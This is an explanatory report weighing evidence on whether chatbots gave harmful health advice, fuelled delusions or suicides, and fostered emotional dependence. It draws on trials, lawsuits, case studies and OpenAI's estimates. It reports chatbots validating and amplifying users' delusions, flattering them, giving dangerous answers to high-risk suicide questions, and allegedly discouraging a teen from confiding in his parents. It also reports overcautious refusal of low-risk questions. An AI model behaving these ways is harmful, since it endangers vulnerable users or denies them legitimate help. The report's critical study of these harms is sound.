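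### Suicide questions graded by risk

A question to a chatbot about suicide could come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone in danger. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) reports how Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues tested chatbots on such questions. They wrote 30 questions, which 13 clinicians sorted into five levels by how much a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. In 2024 they put each question 100 times to each of ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, collecting 9,000 replies.

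ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never gave a direct answer to a very-high-risk question about suicide, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. But ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*. Psychiatric News (2025) reported that ChatGPT was more likely to answer a high-risk question than a low-risk one.

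Gemini's low figure may not reflect better judgment, because Gemini generally did not answer questions about suicide at all, even low-risk ones, one of the researchers said in the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). A person looking for statistics or ways to help a friend would get nothing useful from it. The researcher also said that ChatGPT answered one of the high-risk questions all 100 times, so a modest test could find this failure too.

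The study is narrower than CCDH's. It used single questions without any surrounding conversation, and a direct answer is not always harmful. But the clinicians graded the questions before the chatbots answered, so the results depend less on the researchers' own views of what counts as harm.

An earlier test by McBain's group had more encouraging results. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) compared how chatbots and expert suicidologists rated the appropriateness of various replies to a suicidal person. According to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (2026), Claude came closer to the experts than trained mental health professionals do, ChatGPT did about as well as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini did about as well as untrained school staff. All three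 rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did. A model could therefore be quite good at recognising a suitable reply and still answer a question it should have handled with more care.

Older models had made different errors. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. In one, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT consistently underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt. In another, GPT-4 estimated that risk about as well as professionals but exaggerated suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran in a set of test cases, even the mildest. Too much caution is safer than too little when a life is at risk, but it has drawbacks for people who needed only someone to talk to.

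### When the advice was good

There is also a good deal of evidence in the chatbots' favour. A 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* compared physicians' and a chatbot's replies to questions that patients had posted on a public social media forum. It belongs to a body of work in which people rated text from language models as equal to or better than doctors' writing. Such comparisons can measure how well a reply reads to a judge, but not whether a patient would have understood it or done the right thing afterwards.

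*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested that next step. In this Oxford-led trial, three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache during an evening out, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults imagined themselves in these situations. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, often an internet search.

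When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

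The researchers read a sample of 30 conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and most of those users never supplied enough of it. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions.

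This trial is unusually helpful because its control group shows what people would have decided without a chatbot, a comparison the failure cases lack. Access to a chatbot made people's decisions about where to seek care neither better nor worse, and many people in every group underestimated how urgent their situation was. However, the participants knew they were not really ill, and the scenarios covered common conditions, so the trial provides no evidence about rare illnesses or people in a panic.

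Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, more often than the human participants did, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would struggle with. This is another reason for caution about invented users, since the simulation made the product look safer than it was.

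### Current models

Health questions have become a large part of chatbot use. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, according to an OpenAI figure cited in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their medical records. This contrasts with terms of service that tell people not to use the product for diagnosis or treatment.

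Soon afterwards, a study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of medical emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned the figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, because the original researchers had made the chatbot choose one of four letters, limited the knowledge it could draw on and prevented it from asking questions, conditions very different from a normal conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues put the study's 60 cases to six leading models in four formats and concluded that part of the measured failure came from the test itself. The 51.6% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses.

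*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested whether chatbots recognise psychiatric emergencies. Each chatbot was given a single message with all the relevant facts and asked how urgently the person needed help. The study collected 1,665 confidence ratings across cases of every urgency level, and the chatbots rated an emergency as less urgent than it was 23 times. They reported high confidence in all 23 errors, so a user would have had no warning that the advice was wrong. These were favourable conditions because the message left nothing out. The Oxford-led trial suggests that real people, who forget symptoms or don't know which ones matter, would get worse results from the same models.

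### How often, and to whom?

Nobody outside the companies can say how often early assistants gave harmful advice. That would require knowing how many conversations touched on dangerous subjects, how often the replies in them were harmful, and how often people acted on those replies. The tests measured only the second, and only for questions that researchers had picked because they were risky. The rates on those questions were high. ChatGPT gave harmful replies to 20% of CCDH's plain eating-disorder prompts in 2023 and 53% of its teenage prompts in 2025, and it directly answered 78% of RAND's high-risk questions. These figures do not show that ChatGPT was getting worse, because each test used different questions and a different standard.

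More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, so even a low rate of dangerous advice could affect many of them. Most would probably ignore the advice or check it with someone, but a developer would need to know how many followed it unchecked before calling the total harm small.

The most serious failures in the tests involved children, people with eating disorders and people thinking about suicide, partly because researchers looked for failures involving these groups. But children did use ChatGPT, including 43% of 9- to 17-year-olds in a British survey cited by CCDH. Tessa's users had come to an eating-disorder charity for help, so at least some of those who received its weight-loss advice were probably vulnerable.

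The risk extended beyond teenagers and people in despair. The man with bromide poisoning was 60, had no psychiatric history and knew something about nutrition. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a 2026 lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication keeping her alive. A safeguard that checks only for teenagers or signs of despair would miss an adult who calmly asks a chemistry question and then acts on the answer.

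## Did chatbots contribute to deaths and delusions?

Chatbots very probably strengthened some users' delusions and may well have contributed to some deaths, but nobody knows how many. The cases below involve real people, some of whom left months of chat logs. Those logs can show what the chatbot wrote and when, but not what the person would have done without it.

### A Belgian man and the Chai app

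In early 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties with two young children died by suicide after six weeks of talking to a chatbot called Eliza. His widow found the conversations afterwards and gave them to the newspaper La Libre. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that the chatbot almost always went along with his fears about the climate and did not try to dissuade him when he mentioned suicidal thoughts.

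His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza. The psychiatrist who had treated him agreed, and that opinion carries some weight because the psychiatrist knew his condition. But his widow had been worried about his mental state before the conversations began. *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, a translated Belgian press report, mentions a history of psychological difficulties and says his intense worry about the climate began about two years earlier. The chatbot's founder told La Libre that the team was working on safety and that users who expressed suicidal thoughts now received a message directing them to prevention services.

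Eliza ran on Chai, a companion app that used an open-source language model the company had adapted, according to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023). Belga News Agency identified the original model as GPT-J, a free alternative to GPT-3. The case is therefore not direct evidence about ChatGPT, but it is relevant to the premise that weak models cannot do much damage, because GPT-J was weak even by the standards of 2023. If the widow and the psychiatrist were right, the ability that mattered was keeping up a sympathetic conversation, and a model can do that long before it can do anything that would worry a security expert.

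### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, a companion app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or real people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that her son's mental health had declined severely soon after he began using the app in 2023, and that the company had designed it to manipulate users like him. Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that companies had built a memory into their chatbots that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

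Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she allowed the claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

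Conway held, for the purposes of that case, that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. On this reasoning, a missing age check could count as a defect, but an upsetting opinion might not. The classification matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable for the damage even if it took reasonable care, whereas a service provider is usually liable only if it was careless.

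Conway also thought it plausible that Google had known of the danger. Garcia alleged that Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the founders' model, after employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to its text. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider any evidence from Google about what it had done to correct the problem.

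That evidence never came to trial. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The terms were not public and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The settlement is little evidence about causation either way, because companies settle both when they expect to lose and when they want to avoid an expensive and embarrassing trial over a weak case.

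### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine's parents filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, over his death that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about how to act on them and dissuaded him from telling his parents, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to cut off requests and used it to protect copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)).

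OpenAI published a list of planned safety improvements on the day the suit was filed. In its formal answer that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and also give a dangerous answer, like those ChatGPT gave the invented teenagers in 2025. The referrals are evidence that a safeguard existed, but they also mean that ChatGPT had responded to him more than 100 times as someone who might need help, and the conversation had continued after each one.

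### The Soelberg killing

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, according to the administrator of his estate, and had posted some of the conversations on social media. The administrator and the bank acting as his mother's executor have sued OpenAI separately. Both allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that people were conspiring against him. His estate alleges that the supposed conspirators came to include his mother, and that the deaths would not have happened without his "relationship" with the chatbot.

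The estate's lawyers described a delusional world that Soelberg "was more than ready to believe", according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. So even in the lawsuit against OpenAI, the claim is that the chatbot made an existing vulnerability much worse, not that it created his illness.

OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the estate's suit because the bank's case was already under way in a state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, reasoning that the question of whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused a death was not necessarily the same for the mother as for the son. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death in this way.

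The killing also shows that the people at risk include non-users. OpenAI's terms of use and warnings are directed at users, but Adams had not agreed to anything. A lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raises the same issue on a larger scale, with a woman alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

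### Seven suits in November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs' petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), summarises them.

| Person | Age | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death |
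| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the petition gives both) | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusional disorder |

The descriptions are almost identical because the lawyers used the same phrase, "AI-related delusional disorder", for everyone, including Adam Raine. The phrase is a legal label, not a diagnosis. The lawyers wanted one judge to handle the cases together, so they had a reason to stress their similarities.

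All seven suits and the Raines' suit concern GPT-4o, and the lawyers date the deaths and injuries to April 2025 or later. Shamblin's parents allege that his mental illness followed ChatGPT's upgrade to that model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). These cases are evidence about ChatGPT more than two years after its release, when it had a memory of past conversations and hundreds of millions of users, so they don't show that the version released in November 2022 was equally dangerous. A notoriously flattering update to GPT-4o can't explain all of the cases either, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after Raine died.

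### The San Francisco proceedings

In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve suits against OpenAI into a single proceeding so that the parties would not have to question the same witnesses and argue the same points in each case. The suits included the Raines', the seven from November and the one brought by Suzanne Adams's executor. Judge Ethan Schulman later took over, and in August he appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers and told them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

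*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four new personal-injury and wrongful-death suits against the company in San Francisco in mid-October, the same week that eight state attorneys general sued it separately. One of the four was brought on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, said he had no history of mental health problems and that the police had found no family or emotional cause. In two others, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

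By December 2026 there were 33 suits in the proceeding, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. Conway's ruling on Character.AI favours the families, but she is a federal judge in Florida, and California's courts do not have to follow her rulings.

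No ruling in these cases has decided whether a chatbot caused a death. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement, because the cases have "many factors and circumstances that are often not reflected in the initial filings" (OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026)). Saying so is in the company's interest, but initial filings in lawsuits do often leave out relevant facts. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote. OpenAI holds the complete logs, and outsiders would first see both sides' selections tested at a trial.

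### What "AI psychosis" means

Journalists and lawyers use the term "AI psychosis" for psychosis or mania that develops or gets worse during heavy use of a chatbot. It is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that may involve delusions (false beliefs that evidence does not shift), hallucinations or severely disordered thinking. Mania, which can occur with psychosis, is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with very little sleep.

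The term covers different situations. Someone with no previous psychosis might develop a delusion over weeks of conversation. Someone who already has a delusion might become more certain of it because the chatbot agrees. Or the chatbot might have no effect and merely appear in the delusion, as radios and televisions did for earlier patients. The man poisoned by bromide fits none of these cases, because the bromide made him psychotic and the chatbot played a part only in how he came to eat it.

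In an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that talking to something that seems human, while knowing that it isn't, might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. A chatbot's replies may also reinforce a delusion. If a user suspects that his neighbours are watching him and the chatbot treats this as reasonable, his next message is likely to be more confident, and the chatbot bases its next reply on that message. This can go on for longer than it would with a friend, who would eventually object or leave.

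Clinical evidence began to appear in 2025. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 reported cases and found recurring themes: users came to believe that they had a special mission, that the AI was conscious or divine, or that it loved them. The cases came largely from news reports, so the themes may partly reflect what makes a good story. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had treated 12 patients that year whose psychosis involved chatbots.

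*"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, describes the most informative single case. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the chat logs and found that the chatbot validated and encouraged the belief. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, resumed the stimulants prescribed for her attention deficit disorder, and kept using chatbots heavily.

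The illness returned with its suspected cause, but three things had changed or continued at once, so the relapse doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect. Stimulants can bring on psychosis by themselves, and she had also been short of sleep before the original episode. The logs show that the chatbot reinforced the delusion while it was forming, but not whether she would have become psychotic without it.

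Patient records give a rough idea of how often doctors notice such problems. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed, including some whose delusions it seemed to have strengthened. The number is small, but doctors record only what they ask about or what patients volunteer, and for most of the period studied, few would have thought to ask about ChatGPT. Some patients in the records had found chatbots useful.

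Simulated conversations can test how chatbots respond to a user's delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion grows over 12 messages. Each reply scored 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it went along with it and 2 if it amplified it, and the average was 0.91. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested help or tried to calm the situation. The models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion.

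The models in the simulation were responding to a script, so their tendency to confirm delusions cannot be explained by a sick person's behaviour. That removes one of the main doubts about the real cases, although the simulation cannot show how such agreement affects a person. Together with the hospital case, it makes it very likely that chatbots have strengthened some people's delusions. The evidence that they can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker.

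### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published the first large-scale figures on how often its users showed signs of a mental health crisis, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* used that total to convert OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people.

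| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

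For suicidal planning, 0.15% of 800 million users is 1.2 million. Adding the three groups would count some people more than once, because a user can show several signs in the same week. The figures cover a single week, and different people go through a crisis in different weeks, so the annual totals must be higher.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and used a detection system to look for matches in users' conversations. The company called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

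Rare events are difficult to count in this way, as OpenAI acknowledged. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 out of every million users are planning suicide. If the system detects 90% of them (450 people) and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else (about 1,000 people), it would report about 1,450 people, or 0.145%, and more than two-thirds of them would be false alarms. OpenAI said that it had to tolerate some false positives, but did not publish the rate. The system probably also misses some people, since not everyone in danger mentions it to a chatbot.

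The announcement also reported how ChatGPT handled more than 1,000 difficult test conversations involving delusions, mania and similar problems. The version of GPT-5 released in August 2025 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and the updated version did so in 92%. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these results don't show how often real users received poor replies. It also said that poor replies in real use had fallen by 65% to 80%, but it didn't give the starting rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the 1.2 million received one.

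### Why 1.2 million people are not 1.2 million victims

The estimates measure how many people in apparent danger were talking to ChatGPT. Most of those people would have been in danger even if ChatGPT had not existed. As with health advice, there are no figures for how many received a harmful reply or how many acted on it.

Suicidal planning is common enough in the general population to make OpenAI's figure unsurprising. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 5% of adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year and 1.4% had made a plan. Converting that yearly figure into a weekly one like OpenAI's requires knowing how long plans last, which nobody does. If each plan lasted one week, about 0.03% of adults would be planning suicide in an average week. If each lasted five and a half weeks, the share would be 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's. ChatGPT's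 users are also not a sample of American adults, so the comparison cannot show whether they were at higher or lower risk than other people.

The same goes for psychosis. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 0.3% of people have schizophrenia, which would be about 2.4 million in a group of 800 million. That is about four times as many as OpenAI flagged for psychosis or mania, but many people with the diagnosis are well in any given week, or use ChatGPT only for everyday tasks.

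According to the World Health Organization, about 727,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, ChatGPT's 800 million users would have about 72,000 suicides a year, or nearly 1,400 a week. Those users differ from the world population in age and country, so the true number could be quite different, but it would still be in the tens of thousands. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, journalists and lawyers would have thousands of users' deaths to examine every year, and some of those users would have left long, painful conversations.

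This is a good reason not to infer a wave of chatbot deaths from 33 lawsuits, some of which involve no death, but it doesn't rule out that chatbots contributed to some deaths. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk of suicide by just 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year, a change far too small to stand out in national statistics.

### Prior illness and the direction of cause

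Many of the people in these cases were already unwell. The Belgian man had a history of psychological difficulties, and Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. In 2026 a Californian man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had worsened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Prior illness makes it more likely that the harm would have happened anyway, but a chatbot could still have contributed, because an influence that wouldn't harm a healthy person can be decisive for someone already in danger. The developer of a product used by hundreds of millions of people can expect many of them to be this vulnerable.

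Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. A person who is becoming manic sleeps little, talks a lot and may wear out everyone willing to listen, while ChatGPT is available at any hour. Hundreds of hours of conversation could therefore be a symptom of the illness, a cause of it, or both in turn. Chat logs are most useful for distinguishing these possibilities if they begin before the person became ill. The case for causation is stronger if the chatbot introduced the false belief than if it merely agreed with what the user brought up, though agreeing may have reinforced the belief. It therefore matters whether the Habib family can substantiate its allegation that ChatGPT, without prompting, led a healthy boy into dark philosophical ideas.

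The known cases are also unrepresentative. Lawyers and reporters both look for cases with shocking chat logs. After the first lawsuits drew publicity, other families knew to search a relative's account, so part of the increase in known cases since August 2025 may reflect more searching. Other cases will stay hidden because the family doesn't have the password or doesn't want the conversations read out in court. The Belgian case is public only because the man's widow found the chats and took them to a newspaper.

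People whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty said, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The study had no comparison group, and people who had a bad experience may have stopped using the app before the survey, so it cannot establish that Replika saved 30 lives. But a widow's belief that her husband would still be alive if not for a chatbot is the same kind of evidence, and it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other. The evidence does not establish whether chatbots have raised or lowered the total number of deaths.

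### The records that could settle it

OpenAI has most of the data researchers would need. It knows when each person began using ChatGPT, which version replied, what it wrote and whether the detection system flagged the conversation, but it does not routinely learn who was later hospitalized or died. Researchers could link OpenAI's data to hospital and death records under strict privacy rules, as they already do to study the side effects of medicines. They could then check whether bad replies were more common among users who died than among similar users who did not.

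A better method would be for OpenAI to choose at random which users get a new version first. Companies often release new versions to some users before others. With random selection, prior illness would be equally common in both groups, so any later difference in hospital admissions or deaths would come from the new version. This would measure the effect of one version relative to another, not the whole effect of having ChatGPT, but the difference between versions is what a developer most needs to know.

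At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a study would need to follow about 18 million users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in deaths. OpenAI has had enough users for such a study since at least 2025. A study of people already at high risk, or one that also counted hospital admissions, would need fewer. A trial with a few thousand volunteers could not have detected a difference that small, but it could easily have found the replies that might cause it.

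## Did people become dependent on general-purpose assistants or only on companion apps?

Some people became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, although OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose tool. The share of users who did was probably much smaller than for companion apps, which companies design for friendship or romance. But ChatGPT has so many users that even a small share is a lot of people.

Developers may also never hear about this dependence, because a person who starts to prefer a chatbot to their friends may be happy with it and see no problem to report.

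### How researchers measure dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that is hard to stop or that displaces human contact. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. Fang, Liu and colleagues used four in a month-long trial of ChatGPT (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025).

| What it measures | Questionnaire | Range | Average near the start |
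|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Contact with family and friends | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | "Craving" items from the Affective Dependence Scale, reworded to refer to a chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 4 or 1 to 5 (the paper gives both) | 1.20 |

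Loneliness is a feeling, so it must be measured separately from how much social contact a person has. Problematic use means compulsive use that damages other parts of life. A person can have this problem without feeling any affection for the chatbot, for instance if they can't write an email without it.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, gives examples of statements that people rate, such as "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" for emotional dependence and "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" for problematic use. It also found that the young adults' own sense of whether they depended on AI did not always match the existing measures, especially those based on time spent. Someone may use AI for many hours simply because their job involves a lot of writing.

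### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT in 2025. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used a language model rather than human readers to check more than 3 million real conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name.

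Researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected it to provoke more emotion than text. They compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice on at least one day. Power users showed every emotional sign more often, some more than twice as often.

Emotional conversation was unusual even among power users. The team examined about 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English. For most signs, a majority of these users showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. In the top tenth it appeared regularly, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this group.

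The team also tracked how often each power user showed these signs over time. Most people's rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increases.

In November 2024, 1,743 ChatGPT power users and 2,333 other users answered a survey. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Both groups were sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress about them. People chose whether to answer, so the survey can't measure how common these feelings were. But it gave OpenAI evidence, nine months before the company withdrew GPT-4o, that changing a model could upset people.

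### The four-week trial

In the second study, Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 finished. Each received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally responsive "engaging" voice. They also assigned participants to have personal conversations (such as reflecting on what one is grateful for), non-personal conversations (such as how history shaped technology) or conversations about anything they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

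The table shows the average differences at the end of the trial, in points on each questionnaire, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot.

| Condition | Compared with | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice | Text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | Text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal conversation | Open-ended conversation | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

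Text users were more dependent than people who used a human-sounding voice, and had conversations with more emotional content. All the differences were small, and voice lost its advantage among people who used it for longer. Heavy users of the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use than heavy users of text.

Even these comparisons are not purely randomized, because they adjust for time spent using ChatGPT. People given the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people given text. If the voice caused some of that extra use, adjusting for time removes part of its effect.

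In the most widely quoted result, heavier users of ChatGPT scored slightly higher on emotional dependence. People who spent one standard deviation more time with it per day (a standard deviation is how much people typically differ from the average) scored 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale. They also scored 0.04 higher on problematic use, 0.03 higher on loneliness and 0.05 lower on contact with others.

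Participants chose how long to talk, so this result does not show that heavy use caused the harm. Lonely people may use a chatbot more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's scores near the start, which helps, but it can't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that made someone both lonelier and more talkative. A trial could determine whether heavy use causes harm by assigning some people to use ChatGPT for much longer than others.

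On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month and had slightly less contact with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the holidays. The 61% who dropped out may also have reacted differently from those who finished.

The trial provides little evidence about the most extreme users. Its heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, whereas some people in the lawsuits against OpenAI had spent hundreds of hours in conversation.

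People may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot even if they don't treat it as a friend. In a study by Fang and colleagues, among people who used ChatGPT for longer, those assigned non-personal topics became more emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything. The researchers suggested that some people might have come to rely on it for decisions and lost confidence in making their own. If so, a safeguard that checks only for affectionate language would miss them.

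### The Replika change

Users of companion apps had shown much clearer signs of attachment two years earlier. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors reach sexually inappropriate material. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had behaved as lovers now replied "let's change the subject". Volunteer moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

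De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023, before and after the company removed erotic role-play from the app. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. To check for a seasonal pattern, they compared the same weeks in 2022 and found that the negative share of posts rose by about 12 percentage points more in 2023. In March the company restored erotic role-play for users who had joined before February.

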